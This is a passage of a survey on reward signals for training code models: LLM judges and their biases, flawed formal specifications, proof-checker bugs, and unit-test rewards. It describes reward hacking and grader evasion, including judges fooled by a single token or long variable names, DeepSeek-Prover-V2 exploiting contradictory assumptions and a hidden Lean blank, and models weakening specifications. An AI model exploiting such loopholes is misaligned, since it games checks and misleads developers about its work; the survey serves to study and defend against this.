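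Graders miss many faults in contest programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) uses 1,046 submissions that passed a contest site's standard tests but failed on an input another user found later. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 24% of these as correct, compared with 15% of the submissions whose faults the standard tests catch.

All of those programs are wrong, so a grader could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Deng and colleagues therefore built USACO-Judge, a benchmark of code judges. It has 900 C++ programs, written by five language models and five human programmers, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. A third of the programs are right, and the wrong ones range from near-total failures to near-misses. The researchers reran every program on the official tests to confirm its label.

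Rejecting everything would be right 67% of the time on USACO-Judge. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that read the code without running anything, was right 65% of the time. The same model had rejected 88% of the 1,046 faulty submissions, more than Claude Opus 4.8 did, which suggests that it rejects most programs of either kind. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 86% of USACO-Judge and the best model on 92%. (These percentages combine the benchmark's easy and hard tiers.)

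Some graders also approve code that can't run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) had a small model and two further-trained versions of it regenerate answers to 421 Python problems. For unknown reasons, the trained versions now wrote invalid Python about two thirds of the time, mostly because of an extra or mismatched closing bracket. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, approved 60.6% of one trained version's invalid answers and 83.4% of its valid ones.

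The judge was older than most of the models Mahmud tested. It was also given a reference solution, which may have led it to approve answers that merely resembled the reference. Python's parser rejects all the invalid answers with very little compute, so developers have little reason to leave that check to a grader.

The judge's scores for the two models were nearly the same when reported in the usual way, as the share of problems on which it approved at least one of 128 attempts. The damaged model scored 96.4% and the undamaged one 97.2%. Execution tests on the same answers gave 28.3% and 44.2%. These scores are too low in absolute terms, because many task descriptions omit the function name that the tests require, but they still separate the two models.

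### Agreement with people's choices

Many requests, such as those for a web page or a game, have no single correct output that a test could check. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a website where users give a request to two anonymous models, run both programs, and vote. The researchers used these votes to build BigCodeReward, a benchmark with 4,731 human choices. A model judge reads the user's requests and both final answers, then decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or neither is. In a second condition, it also receives the programs' output, including screenshots.

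Without the program's output, the 15 judges agreed with the users on 44% to 60% of the votes. With it, the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 66.2%, and all seven proprietary models gained between 4 and 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 17 points on requests for diagrams, where a picture shows whether the program worked. But the output helps only a grader that can interpret it. Two models got worse when they were given it, including InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

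Part of the remaining disagreement is presumably noise, since people's tastes differ. The users could also click through a running program, while the model judges had only logs and still images. Still, a grader that disagrees with a third of the votes is a poor substitute for the person who made the request. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

### Features that shift a score without changing behaviour

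Researchers test whether a grader relies on a spurious feature, such as the comment in `find`, by changing the feature without changing the program's behaviour and checking whether the verdict changes.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested how variable names affect model judges by replacing the names in Python programs with random strings of 1 to 48 characters. One-character names made the judges harsher than they were on the original code, which had meaningful names chosen by humans. Names of two or more characters made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong programs, and longer names strengthened the effect. The paper suggests that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

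A shift like this raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\beta$. In GRPO, a bonus that every program in a group shares cancels out, but if only some of the programs get the bonus for having long names, the optimiser makes long names more likely.

Researchers have also tried changing comments, unused functions and claims about who wrote the code. Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew on this work to build edited lists of programs, using three kinds of edit that make wrong programs look better and three that make right programs look worse. Their best 14-billion-parameter grader lost about 4 points on the edited lists, while a grader of the same size trained with a quarter of the reasoning allowance lost 15. These figures combine all the edits, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

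Accuracy on unedited code doesn't reveal this weakness. Another 14-billion-parameter grader, trained on a fixed dataset instead of its own fresh attempts, scored 82.6% on unedited lists, only 5 points below the best grader. But the edits lowered its score by 11.5 points, more than twice the best grader's loss, so the gap between the two more than doubled.

In pairwise grading, the order of the programs can also bias the grader. When Mahmud swapped the order of the two versions of each design, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of the 114 pairs, and weaker models generally favoured whichever version came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right version in both orders on 98% of the pairs. To account for this bias, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports a separate accuracy for decisions that stay the same after a swap. Reward models that score each program separately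 can't have this bias.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that verdicts depend on the choice of model, the task format and the wording of the prompt. One of those studies, CodeJudgeBench, compares 26 judges on pairs of good and bad answers.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more extreme failure, mainly on mathematics and general reasoning questions, in judges that decide whether an answer agrees with a reference. These judges often rewarded answers that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. The paper's proposed fix, adding such answers to the judge's training data with the label "wrong", made the trained judge much more resistant to them but may not protect it against new tricks. For code, a developer can block the crudest version of this failure by requiring the answer to parse and to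 define the requested function.

### What improves a grader

The easiest improvement is to have the grader write its reasoning before its verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. In one of them, it called a circuit correct and then explained that the circuit computes XOR where the specification requires XNOR.

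Asking for the reason before the verdict and telling the model to trace the logic step by step raised the accuracy of three short-answer models by 11 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4.1 rose from 70% to 86%. Mahmud then tested each change separately. Asking for the reason first added 8 points on average. The tracing instruction alone tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by a point, because the model had already given its verdict before it traced the logic. Models that reason at length before answering gained little from either change.

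Asking the same model several times didn't make its grading more accurate. When Mahmud took five samples per design from each of three models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and majority voting changed accuracy by between −1.3 and 0 points. The errors are therefore mostly systematic, which is a problem for a reward because the theory that noise only slows learning assumes that errors average out.

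Graders with tools can gather evidence by running code. A sandbox for writing and running tests raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on USACO-Judge from 71% to 83%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's from 65% to 71%. Most graders trained to judge patches to real projects still read a fixed prompt, but *Dockerless* (2026) describes one that explores the repository before giving a verdict, so it can look up the code a patch depends on.

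Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to use its tools when grading, on 20,000 contest programs with known results. Rewarding it only for the right verdict failed because 85% of the training programs were wrong, so the grader could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without checking them. Its tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58% while its reward rose.

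In the final version, the grader earns 0.05 for correctly calling a program wrong. Most of the reward for a wrong program, 0.75, depends on producing a valid input that breaks it, and separate software checks this. Correctly accepting a right program earns the full 1.0, because no single input can prove a program right. After this training, the grader was right on 87% of USACO-Judge. Across all the benchmarks, the share of wrong programs it could break rose from 41% to 63%.

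The researchers also tried a penalty for accepting wrong programs but did not keep it. Calculated from the published precision and recall on the harder problems, $\alpha$ fell from about 11% to 7% with the penalty, but $\beta$ rose from 23% to 37%, and $J$ fell from about 0.66 to 0.55.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested which parts of such a training recipe matter by removing one at a time and averaging the grader's accuracy over four test sets, including the near-misses and the edited programs. In the full recipe, the grader reasons at length, learns from its own latest attempts, and learns from both right and wrong choices.

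| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| From a fixed dataset | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| From right choices only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

The smallest grader depends most on learning from its own latest attempts. It does worse than guessing without them, presumably because it often fails to give a usable answer. Long reasoning matters most for the largest grader. Learning from wrong choices improves accuracy by 12 to 13 points at every size.

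The graders in the row without long reasoning also had only a quarter of the full recipe's token allowance. For the largest grader, 8 points of the 26-point gap remain when the allowances are equal, and the other 18 come from the larger allowance. On near-misses, removing reasoning was the only change that lowered this grader's accuracy much. It scored 44% without reasoning and 65% to 68% when either of the other two parts was removed instead.

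There is less evidence for rubrics. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) found that stating the criterion in words lets a single reward model score correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security with little interference between them. However, Mahmud notes that more detailed prompts can make models reject correct Python code even more often.

### Predicting what a test would do

A grader can also assess tests instead of programs. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a source file, its existing tests and one new test, and to predict without running anything whether the new test works, whether it increases coverage and whether it raises the mutation score. The labels for the 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go came from running the tests.

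The best model reached an average F1 score of 0.69, up from 0.59 before this training. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. After training, the model did best on coverage (0.76) and worst on mutation score (0.63). On tests that newer language models had written for other projects, it mostly scored between 0.54 and 0.60.

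Bruches and colleagues argue that the predictions can replace execution, partly because the overall shares of useful tests are close. For GPT-5's tests, the model predicted that 33% were useful, compared with 36% when the tests were executed. However, this total combines errors in opposite directions that cancel. The model predicted 41% in Go, where the executed share was 67%, and 27% in Java, where it was 7%. The errors don't cancel for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the model predicted 27% and the executed share was 8%.

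The main advantage is speed, since a larger version graded in under three hours what took several days to build and run. The researchers haven't used the predictions as a reward. If someone did, the policy would optimise an estimate of coverage and mutation score, which are imperfect guides to the bugs a suite finds.

### Judging what tests leave out

The usual argument for a model grader is that it can judge readability and security. Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, covering the five criteria that their reward model scores. They tested more than 40 existing reward models and concluded that these have limited ability to judge anything beyond correctness. Many of the benchmark's labels come from code changes that GitHub projects had merged, and the audit of merged performance fixes showed that a merged change isn't always an improvement.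 These comparisons are therefore less reliable than ones where a test determines which program is correct.

Security is easier to check, because an attack either works or doesn't. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a verifier that runs code and checks how it behaves. On 119 security-critical tasks, the verifier's deterministic stages alone were right 97.5% of the time, and adding a model judge raised this to 98.7%. Having GPT-5.2 judge the source code instead cost $1.23 per example, compared with $0.09 for the whole verifier. For vulnerabilities that an input can trigger, a model grader is therefore most useful as a supplement to running the code.

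Judging whether a program fits the request is harder when an agent has taken many steps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action through a long log and working out their combined effect.

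## Audits of specifications and proofs

A program that a proof checker accepts can still be wrong. The specification may not match the task, the proof may rest on an unproved claim, or the checker or the software around it may have bugs.

### What a missing clause lets through

The specification of `FirstPosition` includes a postcondition that no element before the returned position equals `x`. If the author forgets that clause, Dafny verifies this program:

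```dafny
method FirstPosition(list: array<int>, x: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= list.Length
  ensures pos < list.Length ==> list[pos] == x
{
  pos := list.Length;
}
```

The list's length is an allowed answer, and the condition `list[pos] == x` applies only to answers below the length, so both postconditions hold. The program never reads an element of the list, but the checker is correct to accept it because it satisfies the remaining specification. The last-position loop also verifies, with the same two conditions as its invariants.

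The one-line program is also easier to verify than a program that searches the list, because it has no loop and needs no invariants. A policy that is weak at writing proofs would probably get the one-line program accepted more often than a correct program.

A *weak postcondition* permits outputs that the task forbids. A precondition that excludes hard inputs has a similar effect, because the program can do anything on those inputs. In the extreme case, the specification is *vacuous*, meaning that every program satisfies it. A specification can also be too strict and reject correct programs.

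| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak postcondition | No clause about earlier elements | Some wrong programs verify |
| Precondition excludes hard inputs | No two elements may be equal | Some wrong programs verify |
| Contradictory preconditions | The list must be both empty and non-empty | Every program verifies |
| Postcondition too strong | `&&` in place of `==>` in the clause about `list[pos]` | No program verifies |
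| Precondition missing | Binary search without a sorted list | Correct programs fail |

With `&&`, the clause requires the answer to be the position of an `x` even when the list contains none, so no program can satisfy it.

Contradictory assumptions have already misled one evaluation. In May 2025, users of Lean Zulip (2025), a chat forum for Lean, discussed an error in miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems. The Lean translation of one problem was wrong, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, "solved" the problem by deriving a contradiction from its assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. One user suspected that the model had learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning, though a single example can't establish that.

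### How researchers test a specification

No checker can prove that a specification matches a task described in ordinary language, so researchers compare the specification with a trusted one, run it on examples, or check whether it rejects the outputs of faulty programs.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, start with a comparison. Their benchmark has 189 Lean tasks, each with a reference specification that at least two people reviewed. Let $P$ be the reference precondition, $Q$ the reference postcondition and $\hat Q$ the postcondition that a model wrote. $\hat Q$ lets no wrong output through if, for every input $x$ and output $y$,

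$$P(x) \wedge \hat Q(x,y) \Rightarrow Q(x,y)$$

It rejects no right output if

$$P(x) \wedge Q(x,y) \Rightarrow \hat Q(x,y)$$

The weakened specification of `FirstPosition` meets the condition for right outputs, since removing a clause can't make it reject more outputs. It fails the condition for wrong outputs, because on [5, 5] it accepts position 1, which the reference rejects.

A language model first tries to prove these implications. If it can't, the evaluator checks them on stored examples, with a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect examples per task. Ye and colleagues made the incorrect examples by altering correct ones, much as a mutation tool alters a program.

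*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates model-written specifications without comparing them to a reference. The researchers asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces in Verus, a verifier for Rust. A Verus specification is a logical statement that normally can't run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles such statements into ordinary Rust. They then tested whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and incorrect outputs.

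Many of the examples come from *hacks*, which are inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. If a hack succeeds, the broken program's output becomes a realistic wrong answer that the specification should reject. In the paper's illustration, the task is to find the leftmost 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A specification that omits "leftmost", almost the same missing clause as above, accepts position 3.

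In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) have models write specifications as Python functions. For 2,494 short problems, they collect an average of 68 wrong outputs per problem from faulty programs written by three language models. For 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, they attach the specification to the project's code and run the tests before and after the developers' fix. A good specification rejects the old behaviour and accepts the new.

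Having a model review a specification is less reliable than testing the specification against examples. Agarwal and colleagues' examples showed that 191 specifications written by GPT-5.3-Codex were wrong, but the same model approved 49 of them.

### Specifications that models write

*VeriContest* (2026), another benchmark of contest problems, also measures how well models write specifications. The table shows the best model in each setting and, where available, how often the same model writes a correct program.

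| Benchmark | Best model | Right specifications | Right programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | o3 | 52.3% | 72.6% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | not reported |
| *VeriContest* | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% |
| *CodeSpecBench*, short problems | GPT-5-mini | 47.0% | not reported |
| *CodeSpecBench*, real projects | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.2% | 77.2% |

Models that can solve a problem often can't specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems it had specified wrongly. Knowing the solution may not help much either, since giving models the reference code brought little or no improvement in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

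The rates depend heavily on the setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of Agarwal and colleagues' problems but only 22.6% of those in *VeriContest*. Agarwal and colleagues let the model run the verifier and revise its draft, which may explain part of the gap, but the problems and scoring also differ.

These failure rates also can't be used as false-positive rates for a reward, because they combine errors that accept wrong programs with errors that reject right ones. On the short problems in *CodeSpecBench*, most errors made the specifications too permissive. GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted every valid example for 82% of the problems but rejected every invalid one for only 60%. However, about half of the failed checks involved the type or range of the inputs. A precondition that admits invalid inputs makes the program harder to verify, so it mostly causes false negatives.

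On real projects, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's specifications rejected the faulty behaviour more often than they accepted all the correct behaviour (57% of the issues versus only 37%). Many were too strict or broken, and a specification that fails on everything also rejects the faulty behaviour.

Unreliable specifications can still carry some information. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B specified only about 5% of the short problems correctly, but using these specifications to choose among ten of its own programs raised its success rate from 59.4% to 62.2%. This fits the theory that a noisy signal helps as long as it favours correct programs, although nobody was optimising the programs to satisfy these specifications.

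*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when they are free to change a specification while writing a proof. VeriFast verifies C programs that manipulate memory through pointers. Three models each completed 303 functions from each of three kinds of starting material, and only 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs verified.

At least two researchers compared the pre- and postconditions of each output with the original ones. They judged 87% equivalent, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% different in some other way. Of the 116 weakened specifications, 114 came from the 909 outputs for which the model had only an English description, a rate of 12.5%. The other 2 came from the 1,818 outputs for which the model started from formal conditions. The 12.5% is rough, because the English was ambiguous and the researchers often disagreed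 at first. It also comes from models that were not rewarded for weakening a specification, whereas a policy in training would earn more reward by doing so.

A specification that is equivalent to the original can still be weak if the original was. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a function appends a value to a linked list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be a list without cycles. A function that returned the input list unchanged would satisfy it.

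### Specifications that people write

Developers could avoid many of these errors by having experts write the specifications, but experts also make mistakes. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications by hand for 161 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. They wanted to avoid the flaws of an earlier benchmark with automatically generated specifications, where a program that always returns zero can satisfy some of the specifications. Writing a specification took 25 minutes on average, and a colleague spent another 15 reviewing it.

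In one benchmark, the model writes its own specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In 2025, no system completed all four steps for more than one task.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the same tasks. If an agent reported that a bug made a proof impossible, it had to explain why, preferably with a counterexample. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier study that tested the specifications on automatically generated inputs had flagged only 18 tasks.

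Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain mistakes in writing Lean. The most common mistake, found in 15 problems, is using "and" instead of "if … then", as with the `&&` in the table of specification errors. In another 12, operators bind in the wrong order. The remaining errors concern meaning, and most are misreadings of the task description.

Proofs often succeeded despite these errors. Claude produced accepted proofs for 104 tasks, but 34 of them used a faulty reference, so those proofs don't establish that the programs do what the tasks require. Some of those programs may still be correct, because a program can do more than its specification demands.

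Comparison with a reference can also reject good specifications. Sosso and colleagues judged that Claude had written valid specifications for 159 tasks, but Claude could prove only 67 of them equivalent to the reference. Faulty references explain most of the gap. In 13 other tasks, the English description allowed more than one reasonable reading, usually about unusual inputs, and Claude's reading differed from the reference.

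The equivalence test itself has a loophole. It asks for a proof of

$$\forall f:\ \big(\forall x\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

where $P(f,x)$ here means that program $f$ meets the model's specification on input $x$, and $Q(f,x)$ that it meets the reference. Suppose each specification is impossible to satisfy on some input. Both sides are then false for every program, so the equivalence holds whatever the two specifications require elsewhere. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Comparing the specifications one input at a time would close the loophole, as would requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

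### Claims accepted without proof

Even with a perfect specification, a proof can contain a claim that the checker did not verify. Verification languages allow this so that people can work on one part of a proof and leave the rest for later. A program verifier may have a statement that makes it assume a condition from that point on. A proof assistant lets the author declare an *axiom*, a proposition accepted without proof, or mark a lemma as *admitted*, which leaves its proof blank. Some tools also let the author exclude part of a program from verification.

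A false assumption in a program can make a finished proof worthless, because the verifier can derive every postcondition from that assumption.

The simplest audit searches the text for such constructs. It must allow legitimate uses, since a task may include an unverified assumption about a library. The audit that Ma and colleagues use as part of their reward therefore permits constructs that were in the task from the start. It also extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly.

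A text search can miss a construct hidden inside another command. Lean has a more thorough check that lists every axiom a finished theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms. Any blank left in the proof should appear in the list as an extra axiom, as should any axiom the model invented.

*ProofGate* audits published proofs by prover models. It inspects the axioms, searches for forbidden commands, looks for counterexamples to the theorem, and estimates how well the formal statement matches the informal problem. These checks complement one another because a proof with no suspicious axioms can still prove the wrong statement.

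### Bugs in and around the checker

These audits assume that the checker reports its results correctly. In 2025, a defect in Lean led DeepSeek to credit its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with proofs that were probably invalid. The proofs were for problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from a university mathematics contest. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, warned that they might be nonsense and contain a hidden blank (InfoQ, 2025).

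Lean Zulip users traced the suspect proofs to `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If the search fails, the step remains unproved, and Lean should report an error or warning. The defect apparently suppressed that report, so software that checked only for error messages would have counted the proof as complete. Some users initially compared the problem to bugs in a separate program that passes proofs to Lean.

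A few days later, Jason Rute, one of the participants, wrote on Lean Zulip that any proof the model had found with `apply?` was likely wrong. He thought that listing the proofs' axioms would have exposed the problem, but that rebuilding all the proofs would not have. The list is designed to show the blank and would not have done so here, but the check would still have failed because of a side effect the bug had on the theorem.

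As far as these accounts show, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs, worked correctly. The error arose between the kernel's check and DeepSeek's count of solved problems. A small kernel therefore protects a reward from such errors only if the reward depends on what the kernel checked.

Lean has had other serious bugs since. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a very short "proof" of the theorem as checked, whereas Anthropic's formalisation of the real proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affects every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a preview of version 4.34.

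In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most arose where verified code interacts with unverified code, such as code that communicates with the network or the disk, because the proofs relied on assumptions that the unverified code didn't satisfy.

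In a training system, the unverified part includes the scripts that start the checker, enforce time limits and parse its output. SWE-bench's log parser misread some test results, which shows that such scripts can produce false positives even when the tests are correct.

### Comparison with gaps in tests

A defender of proof checkers can reply that these gaps are smaller than those in a test suite and easier to inspect. Ma and colleagues report that the median specification in DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs, has 16 lines and two postconditions. A person can read a specification of that length in a few minutes, but can't easily tell which input is missing from several hundred tests.

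The verifier can also help find gaps. If a task has only one right answer for each input, a developer can use the verifier to prove that any two outputs that meet the postconditions are equal. The full specification of `FirstPosition` passes this check, but the weakened one fails because it allows 0, 1 and 2 on [5, 5]. To check axioms, the developer only has to compare a list with three expected names. A bug in the checker may affect every task, but fixing it takes only one patch.

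The results from *CLEVER* are the strongest evidence against the claim that specifications are easy to inspect. The functions are short, and people spent an average of 40 minutes on each specification, yet half contained errors. Specifications for real software are longer. In SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on issues from SWE-bench Verified, Ma and colleagues report a median of 117 lines and eight postconditions per specification, and the postconditions often refer to project-specific concepts. Still, Thakur and colleagues could confirm all of the errors in *CLEVER* once the agents had explained them. Errors in a specification may therefore be much easier to confirm than to notice, which would make automated audits worthwhile.

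A small gap in a specification can also let through a badly wrong program. Omitting one line from `FirstPosition` lets through a program that is wrong on every list containing `x`. Any ordinary test with a match, such as searching for 5 in [3, 5], rejects that program, so running a few tests on verified programs is an easy safeguard. But tests and specifications can miss the same error. The last-position program satisfies the weakened specification and passes all three original tests, because nobody had considered a list with two matches.

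## Training experiments with unit-test rewards

Early systems differed in how much detail from the test run went into the reward. CodeRL (2022) derived its reward from the finished program's test results and used a critic to spread it over individual tokens. According to *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), RLTF (2023) gave separate feedback for compilation errors, runtime errors and logic errors. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), as He and colleagues describe it, based its reward for code only on whether the program passed every test.

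Since then, researchers have compared this binary reward with partial credit, trained the same model on weaker and stronger tests, and trained models to write the tests themselves.

### Partial credit

The usual remedy for groups in which every attempt fails is to reward the *pass rate*, the share of tests that a program passes.

Suppose four attempts pass 9, 5, 5 and 0 of a task's 10 tests. All four programs are wrong, so a binary reward gives each of them 0 and the policy doesn't change. With the pass rate as the reward, the mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.319, so the advantages are about +1.33, +0.08, +0.08 and −1.49. The optimiser then reinforces a program that fails one test in ten. This helps if the program needs only a small correction, but does harm if its whole approach can't work.

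Partial credit also changes the scores once the policy finds a correct program. If a fifth attempt passes all 10 tests, it gets +2.00 under a binary reward, and each of the others gets −0.50. Under the pass rate, it gets only +1.19, and the wrong program that passes nine tests gets +0.90.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two rewards with everything else held constant. Li, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench for 768 steps, with 16 attempts per problem, and tested them on 403 held-out problems. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

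| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO on the first model, the pass-rate reward gave faster progress early on, but the binary reward caught up. By the end, the two runs had different outcomes on only 97 of 3,521 training problems. Li and colleagues conclude that partial credit doesn't reliably improve the final result. It may even do slight harm, since pass@16 was about 2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons. However, each gap amounts to only seven to nine problems, and the four comparisons share the same test problems.

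Two refinements didn't help much either. With GRPO, giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@16 of 55.3% for the first model. Switching from the pass rate to the binary reward after 256 steps produced 57.8%, about the same as the binary reward alone.

Programs often passed some of the tests but not all, so the pass rate wasn't close to binary. Among the groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% had three or more distinct values. The pass rate gave plenty of feedback, but that feedback didn't point towards correct programs.

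Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which none of the model's 16 attempts passed every test, and had DeepSeek-R1 write a correct solution to each. They made one small training update from the 16 attempts, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and measured how much the probability of the correct solution changed. On most tasks the change was close to zero. When they added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the attempts, the original solution's probability rose noticeably, whichever reward they used.

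The reason seems to be that wrong programs with high pass rates often use the wrong approach. One task asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in a grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies all the entries together and divides the product by each entry in turn. It passes 84% of the tests, then runs out of time because the numbers become enormous. Another attempt uses the right approach but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. The brute-force program therefore ranks higher by pass rate, even though no small change can fix it.

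DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the wrong attempts into those that a small fix could repair and those with a deeper problem, such as the wrong algorithm or code fitted to the tests. On 225 of the 392 tasks, at least one attempt with a deeper problem had a positive advantage while at least one repairable attempt had a negative one. The updates from such attempts partly cancel out.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A language model sorted the attempts. The probe also tracks only one correct solution per task, so an update towards a different correct algorithm could look like no progress.

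Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also account for the early speed-up. If four attempts pass 6, 5, 5 and 5 of 10 tests, the first gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct program gets under a binary reward when the other three fail. Without this division, RLOO gives the first attempt 0.1 and the correct program 1. Small differences between wrong programs therefore have much more influence under GRPO, and the early speed-up was indeed weaker with RLOO.

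### Weaker and stronger tests for the same tasks

He et al., whose method for generating contest tests came up in the discussion of audits, also measured how better tests affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and a binary reward on about 5,000 problems, once with tests from TACO, an older dataset, and once with their own tests, HardTests. Among programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 61% of those that TACO accepted were correct, compared with 79% for HardTests. TACO accepted 79% of the correct programs, while HardTests accepted 92%. The researchers scored the trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

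| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained on HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the weaker tests left pass@1 slightly below where it started, but the 2.5-point gap in pass@1 between the trained models is small on 105 problems. In a companion experiment, He et al. fine-tuned the same model on its own programs and got a pass@1 of 36.0% with right programs, 34.0% with wrong ones and 32.8% with a random mixture. A mixture is unlikely to be worse than wrong programs alone, so that 1.2-point difference is probably noise. The pass@10 gap between the models trained with the two suites is more convincing, at about eight problems. But HardTests both accepts fewer wrong programs and rejects fewer right ones, so the experiment can't show which improvement helped training more.

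A newer experiment on real software projects isolates the tests better. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check, in which the tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. For 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch received the full reward.

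The researchers strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks. The developers' fix still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, not from how the developers had written their fix. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified at every checkpoint they compared. It reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other model's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%.

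On the training tasks, the model trained with the original tests appeared to do better. The trainer retired a task once all eight attempts at it passed. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests but only 29.0% with the stronger ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues read the gap as an estimate of how much of the apparent success with the original tests was false. Stronger tests could also produce such a gap by rejecting correct patches, but this is unlikely to be the main cause because the model trained with them had better held-out scores.

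In a second comparison, the team trained one model on 7,500 tasks whose description, tests and fix agreed, and another on 7,500 tasks that had failed this audit. The consistent tasks again gave higher held-out scores, but this time training also progressed faster, with 35.3% of them retired by step 250 compared with 23.8% of the others. Since better tests can lower the training reward and better tasks can raise it, the reward curve can't show which dataset is better. This weakens the evidence in *ATGen* (2025), which presents a rising reward curve as proof that its generated tests train a coder better than those of other generators, even though each curve measures success on a different set of tests.

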